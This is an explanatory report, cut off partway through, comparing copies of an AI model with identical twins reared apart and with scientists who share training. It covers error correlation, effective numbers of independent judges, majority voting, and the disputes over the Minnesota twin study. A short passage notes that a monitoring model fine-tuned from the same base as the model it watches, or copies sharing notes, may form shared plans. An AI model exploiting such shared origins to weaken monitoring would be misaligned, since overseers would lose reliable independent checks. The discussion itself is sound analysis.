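# Identical twins and scientists with shared training as comparisons for AI copies

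## What is being compared, and how is likeness between minds measured?

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, and whoever holds the file can run as many copies as their computers allow. A laboratory could give a thousand copies different assignments on one research problem, hoping they would produce as wide a range of ideas and check each other's work as well as a thousand scientists would. Researchers disagree about whether they would. The copies start out identical, so any differences in their thinking must come from what each one reads and does afterward, and from chance. The number of different minds at work could be close to a thousand or close to one.

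This report compares AI copies with identical twins and with scientists who share training. Identical twins grow from one fertilised egg and have almost the same DNA, so they show how much two people who start out alike diverge when their lives differ. Scientists in one training lineage, where teachers train students who later train their own, show how alike people still think after absorbing the same methods and the same taste in problems.

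The most informative twins are the rare ones who grew up in different homes. Twins who grow up together share a home as well as their genes, and their likeness could come from either. Bouchard, Lykken, McGue and colleagues (1990), whose Minnesota study had included more than 100 sets of separated twins and triplets since 1979, regarded such pairs as the simplest and most powerful way to tell the two influences apart. The question of how a shared origin affects AI copies in different surroundings is much the same.

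### What copies share

A language model takes in some text, computes how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model's weights are the numbers it uses in this computation. Training fixes them, and they hold everything the model has learned. In this report, a copy is one running instance of a model, with the same weights as every other instance of that model.

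Two copies can still behave differently because of context or sampling. Context is the text that a copy receives or builds up as it works, including its instructions, documents, notes and earlier output. A persona, a character or role that the copy is told to adopt, is part of the context. Sampling is the random choice among likely next words, which lets a model answer the same prompt in many ways. With the same context and no random sampling, two copies should produce the same text, except for the effects of tiny numerical differences between the machines that run them.

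Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights, so a fine-tuned model is no longer strictly a copy of the original. According to *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), a model that reads a document in context computes a temporary memory from it and leaves its weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning writes the document into the weights, so the model can use it later without seeing it again. A copy that spends a week on one project therefore changes only in its context, and clearing that context restores the original model.

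Chance also affects a model during training, before any copy of it runs. The random seed of a training run is a number that sets its random features, such as the starting weights and the order of the training data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds produce models with different weights.

People often say "the same AI" without distinguishing between several of these things. A forum post, *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”*, distinguishes them using cases from AI safety. A monitoring model and the model it watches may both be fine-tuned from one base model, in which case they share their early training but not their weights. Two instances with identical weights may share no context, or they may read and write the same notes, which gives them shared knowledge and lets them form shared plans. The thousand copies keep the same weights throughout, but they become less alike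 as they work on different assignments and more alike again if they share a notebook.

### Four ways to be alike

"Thinking differently" can also mean several things. Two minds can differ in ability (how often they are right, and on how hard a problem), in style (tone, length, order of argument), in their choice of idea (which approach they try), and in their errors (which questions they get wrong). A match on one doesn't imply a match on another. Two students can both score 75 out of 100 and have no wrong answer in common. If you tell one copy to be a cautious statistician and another to be a brash inventor, their answers may look nothing alike but rest on the same mistake.

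The gap between ability and errors has a standard measure. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, wanted to know whether people and image-recognition networks identify objects in the same way, and argued that equal accuracy can't settle it, because two very different strategies can reach the same score. They looked instead at whether two observers fail on the same pictures. Some overlap is bound to occur by chance. If observers i and j are right with probabilities p_i and p_j, and their successes are unrelated, both will be right or both wrong on this share of trials:

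c_exp = p_i·p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j)

Error consistency then measures how far the observed overlap, c_obs, exceeds that:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If two observers are each right 75% of the time, chance alone would make them both right or both wrong on 62.5% of trials. If this happens on 85% of trials, κ is (0.85 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or 0.6. A κ of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same items.

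Geirhos and his colleagues applied this measure to sixteen networks, all trained on the same large photograph collection, and to human volunteers who saw distorted pictures for a fifth of a second. Although the networks differed in design, in all three experiments they agreed with one another about which pictures were hard more than the people agreed among themselves. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero in two of the three experiments, so systems with respectable accuracy can fail on quite different things. These networks were old and simple, but the measure is still in use, and *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) defines it in the same way. The measure's main limit, which Geirhos and his colleagues state themselves, is that shared errors are necessary for a shared strategy but don't prove one, since two different methods can produce the same output.

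Style and choice of idea have no equally settled measure. For ideas, a rough measure is to sample many answers from a model and check which ideas appear at least once. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports such a count for three models, 150 questions and 16 responses per question. The most common answer was correct in 78.4% of cases, and the correct answer appeared somewhere among the 16 in 87.7%. At least one response was therefore correct in 43% of the cases where the most common answer was wrong. This suggests that a model can produce ideas that its most common answer doesn't show, but in the other 57% of those cases, all 16 responses were wrong.

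### Twin correlation and the size of a gap

Twin researchers mostly study traits measured as numbers, such as height or IQ, and report likeness as a twin correlation, r, which is an intra-class correlation. *Exploring the origins of asthma*, a review of twin studies, describes an intra-class correlation as a figure computed from the covariance of the two scores in each pair. It runs from 0, where twins are no more alike than strangers, to 1, where they match exactly.

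A correlation is hard to picture, and it is easy to hear 0.75 as "three-quarters identical". Converting it into an expected gap helps. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that the members of a pair correlate at r. The difference between their scores then has variance 2σ²(1 − r), and so a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − r)). The average size of a bell-curve quantity centred on zero, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Multiply the two together:

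expected gap = 2σ√((1 − r)/π)

IQ tests are scaled so that σ is 15. The formula then gives these gaps:

| Correlation r | Share of the strangers' gap that remains, √(1 − r) | Expected gap in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (strangers) | 100% | 16.9 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 12.0 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 8.5 |
| 0.9 | 32% | 5.4 |
| 0.99 | 10% | 1.7 |

The gap equals the distance between strangers multiplied by √(1 − r), where r is the correlation. This factor falls slowly until r is nearly 1. At a correlation of 0.75, the gap is still half the distance between strangers, and it takes a correlation of 0.99 to reduce it to a tenth.

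Measured IQ differences are close to the formula's predictions. *IQ differences of identical twins reared apart* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.75 for the earlier studies and an average gap of about 8.0 points, compared with a predicted 8.5. *Schooling impacts IQ* gives a typical difference of 12 points for ordinary siblings, as the formula predicts for a correlation of 0.5.

Both r and σ depend on the population. A twin correlation compares the differences within pairs with the differences among everyone in the study, so the same pair of twins would count as less alike in a very uniform population and more alike in a varied one. The choice of population is fairly natural for people, but it isn't obvious for AI copies. They could be compared with other companies' models, other training runs of the same design, or human beings, and the "twin correlation" will change with the choice.

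### What a crowd of correlated judges is worth

Error correlation, ρ, measures how much two judges' errors vary together across questions. It is a much better guide to whether a second opinion is worth having than the gap in the judges' ability. When answers are simply right or wrong, ρ is the correlation between two lists, one per judge, with a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one.

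The reason for averaging several judges is that their errors partly cancel. Let n judges each make errors of variance s², with correlation ρ between any two of them. The error of their average has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For m fully independent judges it would be s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number, the count of independent judges who would average as well as the group does:

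effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ and never passes it.

| Error correlation ρ | Effective number, 10 judges | Effective number, 1,000 judges | Ceiling, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |

When the errors of a thousand judges correlate at 0.5, the average of their judgments is no more accurate than the average from two independent judges, and the last 990 add almost nothing. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources yields the same information as some smaller number of independent ones.

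Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. The mean error correlation was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with similar correlations could raise that number only to about 2.6. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

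Kohli tested whether this correlation only reflects questions that are hard for everyone by simulating independent judges whose accuracy varied with how much the human annotators disagreed about an item. Such judges would have reached about 94%, and difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall. The human labels are debatable on items where people disagree, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings, but that doesn't explain why the models would all depart from the human majority together.

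Those were different models, and copies of one model presumably do worse. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) offers a partial check. Its main panel of ten judges had an effective number of 3.51. It also includes a pair of judges built from one Qwen model by the same further training, differing only in the random seed. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The common origin raised the correlation, but it was still far from 1. Copies don't differ even in seed, so their errors should be more correlated unless sampling and context lower the correlation.

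The effective number applies only when everyone answers the same question. A thousand copies that each read a different paper will get through a thousand papers, however correlated their errors are, but they don't provide a thousand independent opinions about any one paper.

### What averaging removes

For copies there is a natural way to see where ρ comes from. Split a copy's error on a question into a part that the weights fix, which every copy has in common, and a part that comes from sampling or from that copy's own context. Write the common part as B and the private part of copy i as D_i:

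error of copy i = B + D_i

Averaging over many copies makes the D_i cancel and leaves B untouched. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 100, the weights incline the model towards 110, and individual answers scatter around 110 with a standard deviation of 20. The average of a thousand copies will fall within a point or two of 110. A million copies would land on 110 more exactly, and be just as wrong. If the two parts are unrelated, the error correlation is the common part's share of the total variance:

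ρ = Var(B) / (Var(B) + Var(D))

Raising the ceiling of 1/ρ requires making the common part smaller relative to the private part. More random sampling does this only by adding noise that averaging then removes, so the average gets no closer to the truth. Adding a document that corrects the model's mistake to the context is better because it reduces B itself. But context can also do harm, because any error in an instruction or set of notes that every copy receives becomes part of what they have in common.

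When judgements are averaged, their errors cancel only if they fall on both sides of the truth. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, a study of human judgement, calls this bracketing. It uses bracketing to explain why averaging helps a large crowd a great deal when its members judge independently, but very little when their errors are heavily correlated.

A person's two answers to the same question are somewhat like answers from two copies. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, showed volunteers between 50 and 100 asterisks and asked how many they had seen, over 60 trials. The average of one person's responses was more accurate than a single response, and the average across different people was more accurate still. In a second experiment, the volunteers first practised on 12 trials with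 feedback. They became much more accurate, but averaging one person's guesses no longer helped, because practised people gave nearly the same answer every time. Averaging across different people still helped. If copies of a capable model behave like practised estimators, which is only an analogy, repeated sampling will help less as models improve.

### What a majority vote does

The answers to many questions can't be averaged. Someone who asks many copies such a question will usually take a vote, which can make a shared error worse.

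Suppose a question has two possible answers and each copy, sampling independently, picks the right one with probability 0.6. If 1,001 copies vote, about 601 will be right, give or take 15 or so. A majority takes 501 votes, so the chance that the majority is wrong is below one in a billion.

If the probability is 0.4 instead, about 400 copies will be right, again give or take 15, and the chance that the majority is right is below one in a billion. A single copy would be right two times in five, but the vote is practically certain to be wrong. The agreement of about 600 copies would also look like strong evidence for the wrong answer.

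*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves the general result. As more samples are drawn from one model, the probability that the right answer gets more votes than a given wrong one tends to 1 if the model is more likely to produce the right answer, to 0 if it is less likely to, and to one half if the two are equally likely. With more than two possible answers, the right answer doesn't need a probability above 0.5 to win. If it comes up 40% of the time, it wins when the wrong votes are spread over many answers, and loses when one wrong answer comes up more often.

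The copies here sample independently on any one question, but their errors are correlated across the test because they share the same chance of success on each question, and that chance varies between questions. Suppose it is 0.6 on six questions in ten and 0.4 on the other four. A single copy scores 52%, and the majority vote of 1,001 copies scores 60%. The error correlation across the test is only about 0.04, yet adding more copies will not lift the score above 60%. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) analyses such mixtures in general. Success chances of q and 1 − q are equally far from 0.5 but have opposite effects on the vote, so a larger vote can help on some questions while it hurts on others.

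*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured this effect in two small models, a Qwen and a Llama, on 198 hard science problems. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because accuracy rose a lot on a few problems. Stronger models would fall below the threshold on fewer of these problems, but presumably they would still do so on problems at the edge of their ability, where a research group would most want a second opinion.

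Voting is also a wasteful way to use varied ideas. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) contrasts it with picking the best of many attempts. If a test such as a proof checker or an experiment can recognise a correct answer, any chance of producing that answer is useful, and more varied attempts help. In a vote, the correct answer has to be the most likely one, and extra variety can make it rank lower. The value of differences among copies therefore depends partly on whether someone can check the results.

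### Two correlations that are easy to confuse

The effective-number formula needs an error correlation, which is calculated across questions and describes whether two judges miss the same ones. The twin studies report how alike twins' total scores are, using a correlation across pairs of people. Using the 0.75 correlation for separated twins' IQ as ρ would make a thousand identical twins count as 1.33 people, but the twin data don't support that conclusion.

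Suppose two twins each answer 75 of 100 questions correctly on an IQ test. Their scores are identical, but the number of questions they both get wrong could be anything from 0 to 25. If it is 25, their error correlation is 1 and the second twin's answers add nothing to the first's. If it is about 6, the correlation is zero. If it is 0, the correlation is negative, and each twin is right wherever the other is wrong.

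The two figures also have different baselines. A twin correlation is calculated from each person's distance from the population average, while an error is a distance from the truth. A false belief that everybody holds doesn't raise a twin correlation, because it makes twins no more alike than strangers. Yet averaging people's opinions would not correct that belief. Finding out whether identical twins make the same mistakes requires comparing their answers question by question.

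## How alike are identical twins who grew up apart?

Identical twins who grew up in different homes usually have much closer IQs than two strangers, and they are moderately alike in personality, interests and social attitudes. Researchers still argue about how much of this likeness comes from genes. Most of the pairs volunteered, and many had met before testing.

### From likeness to heritability

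Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait within one population that goes with genetic differences. To see how separated twins can measure it, split a person's score into a genetic part, G, and a part for everything else, E, which includes upbringing, chance and errors of measurement. If the two parts are unrelated,

heritability = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E))

Identical twins have the same G. Twins who grow up apart each have their own E, so their correlation is

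r = (Var(G) + Cov(E₁, E₂)) / (Var(G) + Var(E))

The covariance, Cov(E₁, E₂), measures how much the twins' separate lives push their scores in the same direction. If their lives are unrelated, it is zero and r equals the heritability, so a correlation of 0.7 would mean a heritability of 70%. Anything the twins share besides genes, such as similar neighbourhoods or the same year of birth, can make the covariance positive and the heritability estimate too high. Most of the dispute over these studies is about the size of this covariance.

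Heritability describes differences among people, so a heritability of 70% doesn't mean that genes supply 70 of a person's 100 IQ points. Nobody can divide one person's score this way, because a person needs both genes and an upbringing to have a score at all. Thomas Bouchard, the psychologist who led the Minnesota twin study, writes in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2023) that a seed in a glass jar will not grow into a plant, yet people can still study the genetics of corn. Heritability in corn describes differences among plants that did grow, in the range of soils they grew in. It would rise if every field had the same soil, because Var(E) would shrink while the genes stayed the same.

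Even when heritability is high, the twins in a single pair can also differ widely. Gladys and Helen, separated twins in an American study of 1937, had IQs of 92 and 116. Joseph (2022) reports in *A Reevaluation of the 1990 “Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart” IQ Study* that Bouchard himself once attributed this gap to Gladys's less favourable upbringing. If separated twins correlate at 0.75 and scores follow a bell curve, about one pair in 40 will differ by 24 points or more.

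### The Minnesota study

Bouchard's team tested separated twins from 1979 to 2000. Most were volunteers who had learned of the project from the media. According to Joseph, 45% of the final sample came from the United States and 32% from England. Each pair spent a week taking psychological and medical tests. By 1990 the team had seen 56 identical pairs and 30 fraternal pairs, who come from two eggs and share on average half of the genes that vary between people.

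The identical twins in the 1990 sample were 41 years old on average. They had spent about five months together before they were separated, and then about 30 years apart before they met again. The fraternal twins were separated later. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Special Mental Abilities in a Sample of Twins Reared Apart* (Bouchard, Segal and Lykken, 1990) describes a smaller sample, in which the average age at separation was 0.3 years for identical twins and 1.1 years for fraternal twins.

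Bouchard and his colleagues published their main results in *Sources of human psychological differences* (1990). They concluded that about 70% of the variance in IQ went with genetic variation. They also found that on personality, interests and social attitudes, identical twins from separate homes were about as alike as identical twins from the same home. These are some of the correlations, as Joseph tabulates them from the paper:

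| Measure | Identical twins raised apart | Identical twins raised together |
|---|---|---|
| IQ, Wechsler test | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| IQ, Raven and Mill Hill tests combined | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Personality, Multidimensional Personality Questionnaire | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Personality, California Psychological Inventory | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Occupational interests | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Religiosity | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Traditionalism in social attitudes | 0.53 | 0.50 |

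Applying the gap formula to the Wechsler correlations gives an expected gap of 9.4 IQ points for twins raised apart, 5.9 for twins raised together, and 16.9 for strangers. On the first personality questionnaire, a correlation of 0.50 means that the expected gap between twins raised apart is 71% of the gap between strangers. If the scale has a standard deviation of 10, that is about 8 points for the twins and 11 for strangers. Even by the study's own figures, two people with the same genes have quite different personalities, and growing up in the same home barely changes that.

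The effect of a shared home on IQ is less clear, because it appears on the Wechsler test but not on the Raven or Mill Hill tests. The samples are also small, with 42 to 48 separated pairs for each IQ measure. With 48 pairs, a correlation of 0.69 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 0.8. In *Reared-apart/reared-together Chinese twins and virtual twins*, Segal, Niculae and colleagues (2021) report average correlations of 0.77 for identical twins raised apart and 0.86 for those raised together. They add that the figure for twins raised together comes largely from young twins who still live at home and share their schooling, so part of the difference may disappear once the twins leave home.

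### Children adopted into different countries

Adults have to describe their childhoods to researchers from memory. Nancy Segal, a member of the Minnesota team, was able to study separated twins while they were still growing up. China's One-Child Policy, in force from 1979 to 2015, led parents to abandon hundreds of thousands of baby girls, some of them twins. Orphanages placed some of these twins with different families abroad, often without knowing they were twins.

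Segal and colleagues followed 15 identical and 7 fraternal pairs, nearly all girls, who had been separated much more completely than the twins in the older studies. The twins were separated at about four months old on average and took their first IQ tests at about nine. By then they had spent an average of 94% of their lives apart, although all but one of the pairs had already met. In four pairs the twins lived in different countries, and in three of those they spoke different first languages.

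Segal later retested young separated identical twins. According to PsyPost's *Groundbreaking study reveals the impact of genetics on IQ scores over time*, their IQs became more alike as they grew older, even though they lived in different homes. This result would be weak on its own because there were so few pairs, but it fits a pattern found in larger studies. In *The Wilson Effect*, Bouchard (2013) reviewed twin and adoption studies across many ages and found that the heritability of IQ rises through childhood, levels off at about 0.80 by age 18 to 20, and stays there well into adulthood.

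A common explanation for why genes matter more with age is that people choose more of their own surroundings as they grow up. A child who likes reading will ask for books in almost any home, and her twin will probably do the same in another. Bouchard and his colleagues suggested in 1990 that genes influence the mind largely in this indirect way. Their estimate of heritability therefore includes the effects of reading and schooling that twins seek out because of their genes. Joseph objects that this counts environmental causes as genetic ones. Bouchard replies that the study was about populations and that the mechanism was only a conjecture. The objection doesn't change how alike the twins are, but it is a reason not to read "70% genetic" as meaning that experience does little.

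Segal also studied a pair of identical twins who grew up in South Korea and the United States. Dolan (2022) reported in *Psychologists found a "striking" difference in intelligence after examining twins raised apart* that they had lived in entirely different cultures and families. Their IQs differed by 16 points, which is almost the average difference between two strangers. We can't tell from one pair which of the many differences between their lives caused the gap. The gap also isn't very unusual, since about one pair in eight would differ by at least 16 points if the correlation between twins' IQs were 0.75.

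### When the twins' schooling differed

If the surroundings of separated twins matter, pairs with very different surroundings should be less alike than pairs with similar ones. Horvath and Fabricant (2025) tested this for schooling in *IQ differences of identical twins reared apart*. They searched a century of published studies, found 87 identical pairs with enough biographical detail, and sorted them by how similar the twins' education had been.

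The blog post *New Twin Study Clashes With "Brains Make Minds" Claim* (2025) gives the size of each group. The sizes look right, because the three average gaps, weighted by group size, average 8.7 points, close to the 8.6 that *Schooling impacts IQ* reports for all 87 pairs. The last column below shows the result of applying the gap formula to each group's correlation.

| Schooling | Pairs | Average IQ gap | Correlation | Gap predicted from the correlation |
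|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 52 | 5.8 | 0.87 | 6.1 |
| Somewhat similar | 25 | 12.1 | 0.80 | 7.6 |
| Very different | 10 | 15.1 | 0.56 | 11.2 |

Twins raised apart with similar schooling were about as close in IQ as twins raised together, while those with very different schooling were nearly as far apart as strangers. The Brighter Side of News' *New identical twin research upends the nature vs. nurture debate* describes the second group as pairs whose schooling differed in system, location and length. The classification therefore rests on judgements about old case histories and combines several differences that might have separate effects.

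The correlation of 0.56 for twins with very different schooling comes from only ten pairs. The true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.86, so this result can't establish that these twins were less alike than the others. The average gaps are stronger evidence, because they are also large among the 25 pairs in the middle group. But that group's 12-point gap is hard to reconcile with its correlation of 0.80, because the two would match only if the scores had a standard deviation of about 24, far above the usual 15. The group may have contained some extreme scores, or Horvath and Fabricant may have calculated the correlation in a way that leaves out part of the difference between twins.

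Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A twin who has an early illness or injury may do worse on tests and leave school sooner, in which case the IQ gap would have caused part of the schooling gap. And if schooling has such large effects, deliberate attempts to raise IQ ought to work better than they do. *Schooling impacts IQ* notes that it has been surprisingly difficult for large programmes to change children's IQ reliably.

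There appears to be no published reply to Horvath and Fabricant yet, but Bouchard had already criticised earlier attempts to regroup similar data. In 1980 the sociologist Howard Taylor reported that separated twins' IQs correlated at 0.75 if relatives had raised them and at 0.56 if unrelated families had. Some of the original researchers had given each twin more than one IQ test. When Bouchard repeated the comparison with the alternative test, the order reversed: the correlation was 0.66 for twins raised by relatives and 0.77 for those raised by unrelated families. A sample of this size can be divided in many ways, and some divisions will show large differences by chance. The schooling result would be much more convincing if it appeared in new pairs or on a second test.

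Horvath and Fabricant have a stronger argument that a single correlation for a whole group hides what happens in individual pairs. In their sample, 52 of the 87 pairs had similar schooling. When most separated twins go to similar schools, and schooling varies from one pair to the next, it isn't safe to set the covariance term in the formula to zero.

### How separate were they?

Jay Joseph, a psychologist in private practice in California, has long argued that most twins described as "reared apart" were not truly reared apart. He reviewed the case histories of 75 identical pairs from the three pre-Minnesota studies he still considers usable. In a third of the pairs, the twins had spent at least their first year together. In three-quarters, they had contact with each other while growing up. In 56%, at least one twin had gone to live with a relative, and in 23%, the twins either later lived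 together for at least a year or grew up next door to each other.

The Minnesota twins also varied widely in how much contact they had before testing. The average was 112.5 weeks, and the range was from one week to 1,233 weeks, or almost 24 years. Much of this contact may have come after the twins met again as adults, when it would have had less influence on how their minds developed.

Bouchard accepts that the twins had contact. He argues that if contact made twins alike, the pairs with the least contact should be less alike, and they aren't. His best evidence comes from the psychologist Susan Farber, a critic of these studies who had classified some of the older pairs as highly separated. Bouchard calculated a correlation of 0.76 for the 39 highly separated pairs, compared with 0.75 for all 82 pairs. He also cites a 1992 Swedish study by Pedersen and colleagues, in which neither the age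 nor the degree of separation affected how alike the twins were.

This is good evidence that contact doesn't explain most of the likeness in IQ. It can't rule out a smaller effect, because with 39 pairs the margin of error runs from roughly 0.59 to 0.87. It is also weak evidence about attitudes and interests, which two years of getting to know each other might influence more easily than IQ.

Nobody outside the Minnesota team's circle can repeat this check on the team's full data. Joseph reports that the team refused several critics' requests to examine the raw data and case histories, but gave access to colleagues it trusted. Bouchard answers that the university required the team to guarantee confidentiality, and that some of the twins would be easy to identify even today. He points to a pair in the 1937 study who sued because the researchers had revealed their IQs. Confidentiality is a good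 reason not to publish life histories, but a weaker reason to refuse critics the access that friendly colleagues received, since both groups could have signed the same confidentiality agreement.

### Similar homes and a shared birth year

Twins who never met could still have grown up in similar homes. Relatives and adoption agencies don't place children at random, and they may choose families of a similar class for both twins. Joseph lists this selective placement among fifteen influences that separated twins could share, along with nutrition, culture, looks and the experience of being adopted.

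Placing separated twins in similar homes adds p × c to the correlation between their IQs, where c is the share of IQ differences that comes from differences between homes, and p is the correlation between the twins' homes in whatever affects IQ. If homes have little effect on IQ, this addition is small even when p is high.

The IQ correlation between unrelated children who grow up in one home gives an estimate of c, because the children share the home but none of the family genes. Segal and colleagues cite older correlations of about 0.3. If c were 0.3 and the homes of separated twins were correlated at 0.5, similar placement would add 0.15 to the twins' correlation, which is enough to matter. But Bouchard points out that the similarity between adoptive siblings is extremely small by adulthood, and the Minnesota twins were adults. If c were 0.05, even perfectly matched homes would add only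 0.05. Bouchard's team also examined nine features of the twins' homes and found that similar placement did not explain the twins' likeness.

Twins also share a birth year, and average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century (the Flynn effect). Joseph argues in *The 2023 Cremieux Reared-Apart Twin IQ Figure* that people born in the same year therefore have something in common that strangers of different ages don't, and that researchers should compare twins with strangers matched for age, sex and social class. Bouchard replies that the team corrected its scores for age and sex, and asks whether all the children in one classroom have the same IQ.

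Birth year probably has a modest effect. If the twins' birth years had a standard deviation of 12 years and nobody had corrected for age, then at 0.3 points a year, birth year would contribute a standard deviation of 3.6 points. That is about 6% of the total variance, and it would raise the twin correlation by about 0.06. Bouchard's answer works less well for country and culture. He is right that growing up in different countries should make twins less alike, but most separated twins presumably grew up in the same country as each other, and the sample mixed Americans, Britons and others. If British twins as a group answered a test or questionnaire differently from Americans, the members of each pair would look more alike, and correcting for age and sex doesn't remove this effect.

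Looking alike could also make identical twins who grew up apart similar in personality, because strangers may treat them alike even in different towns. Segal tested this idea with pairs of unrelated people who look like twins. Bouchard reports that their physical likeness had no meaningful connection with likeness in personality.

### The missing fraternal twins

Comparing identical twins with fraternal twins who also grew up apart could settle much of this argument. Like identical twins, fraternal twins share a birth year and may have been placed in similar homes, but they share only half as much of the DNA that varies between people. Bouchard planned from the start to use them as a control group, partly to find out whether selective placement or the recruitment of unusually similar volunteers explained the similarity of identical twins.

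In the simplest genetic model, separated fraternal twins correlate at half the heritability, plus whatever the shared surroundings add. Call that addition b:

- Identical twins raised apart: r = heritability + b
- Fraternal twins raised apart: r = heritability / 2 + b

Subtracting the fraternal correlation from the identical one removes b and leaves half the heritability. The 1990 paper gave no results for fraternal twins. Bouchard and his colleagues explained that they were short of space and that 30 fraternal pairs were too few. Joseph finds this unconvincing, because the same team published fraternal correlations for other traits at around that time from samples of 25, 27 and 31 pairs. Some of the missing figures came out much later, and Joseph compared them:

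| IQ test | Identical twins apart (74 pairs) | Fraternal twins apart (52 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Wechsler | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Raven | 0.55 | 0.42 |

On both tests, a difference this large would turn up by chance about one time in six if identical and fraternal twins were equally alike. Joseph notes in his later post that the average gaps at the study's end were also close, at 7.07 points for identical twins and 8.78 for fraternal twins. He concludes that the study found no evidence that genes influence IQ.

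That conclusion is too strong. Doubling the Wechsler difference gives a heritability of 0.24, but with samples of this size the true value could be anywhere from zero to about 0.75. The comparison is too imprecise to tell Joseph's view from Bouchard's. The result still fits poorly with the Minnesota team's view. If heritability were 0.62 and b were zero, fraternal twins would correlate at about 0.31, and a study of this size would have had roughly a 70% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The higher fraternal correlation is weak evidence that something besides genes made both kinds of twins alike, possibly selective placement, biased recruitment or the fraternal twins' later separation, though it could also be due to chance. Parents who resemble each other in IQ would also raise the fraternal correlation, because their children would share more than half of the relevant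 genes.

In his reply, Bouchard says that the 1990 paper was meant to replicate earlier studies of identical twins, and that its first sentence mentioned the fraternal twins as part of ongoing work. He relies more on other research. The Swedish study included identical and fraternal twins, raised apart and raised together, and estimated a heritability of 0.81 with no effect from sharing a home. Between 1937 and 1992, different teams found similar correlations for identical twins raised apart, in three languages and with different tests. He argues that every study has flaws, but that the flaws differ between studies.

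This defence works better against flaws that vary from study to study, such as a poor test or an odd sample, than against flaws the studies share. In nearly all of them, twins came from the same culture and birth year, and many came forward because they already knew they had a twin. The Swedish results and the small influence of adoptive homes on adult IQ still make a substantial genetic contribution much more likely than none, though the exact figure of 70% is less reliable.

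### How different were the homes?

Even a perfectly accurate correlation would apply only to the range of lives that the twins had led. Suppose that separated twins correlate at 0.75 in IQ, but that the differences between their lives then came to have twice as large an effect, while the genetic differences among people stayed the same. The expected gap would double from 8.5 to about 17 points, as large as the present gap between strangers, and the correlation would fall to 0.43. (This treats everything that isn't genetic as an effect of surroundings, when part of it is chance and measurement error, the subject of a later section.)

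Most separated twins probably grew up in a fairly narrow range of homes. Adoptive families have usually had to satisfy an agency, and few are very poor. About nine in ten parents in Segal's Chinese study had at least some college education or specialised training. The Minnesota twins had an average IQ of 108, and their scores seem to have varied less than usual. A correlation of 0.62 and an average gap of 7.07 points between twins imply a standard deviation of about 10, compared with 15 in the general population.

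Bouchard denies that a narrow range of family backgrounds distorts the results. His team compared 21 features of family background and found that they generally varied more among the adopted twins than in a comparison group of people who weren't adopted, mostly the twins' spouses. This fairly answers the charge that the twins' homes were more uniform than ordinary homes. But the comparison group had also led ordinary lives, so the finding can't show what would happen to twins whose lives fell outside the ordinary range.

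Some evidence suggests that the answer would change. Segal and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Turkheimer and colleagues, in which genes explained almost none of the differences in IQ in very poor families, while environmental factors explained 60%. The pattern was reversed in well-off families. This may be because poor children often lack what they need to develop their abilities, so their scores depend more on what they happened to get.

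Two sets of twins in Colombia come closer to an extreme comparison. A hospital accidentally swapped one baby from each of two identical pairs, so two boys grew up in the capital and their identical twins grew up in a village. According to a reader's comment under *Schooling impacts IQ*, the city boys had 16 years of schooling and the village boys had five, and the city twin had the higher IQ score in both pairs, by 22 points in one and 7 in the other. The average gap of 14.5 points is well above the usual 8 or so, though it comes from only two pairs. Even the village boys had a family, a common language with their twins and several years of school. The twin studies don't show how far two people with the same genes would differ if one of them went without any of these.

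## Do identical twins make the same mistakes and have the same ideas?

Identical twins raised apart usually have similar IQs, but people with equal scores can make different mistakes, and a second opinion is most useful when the mistakes differ. Similarly, a laboratory gains more from two inventive researchers if they have different ideas.

Twin researchers have rarely compared individual mistakes or ideas. More often they have measured whether twins are equally prone to a certain kind of error, which is more relevant to this question than similarity in IQ.

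### Errors of judgement

*The Behavioral Genetics of Behavioral Anomalies* (Cesarini, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) used survey answers from more than 11,000 Swedish twins to study common departures from textbook rationality. About a third of the twins were identical, according to *Can't stand putting your money at risk?* (Pinker, 2011), a newspaper column based on an interview with Cesarini.

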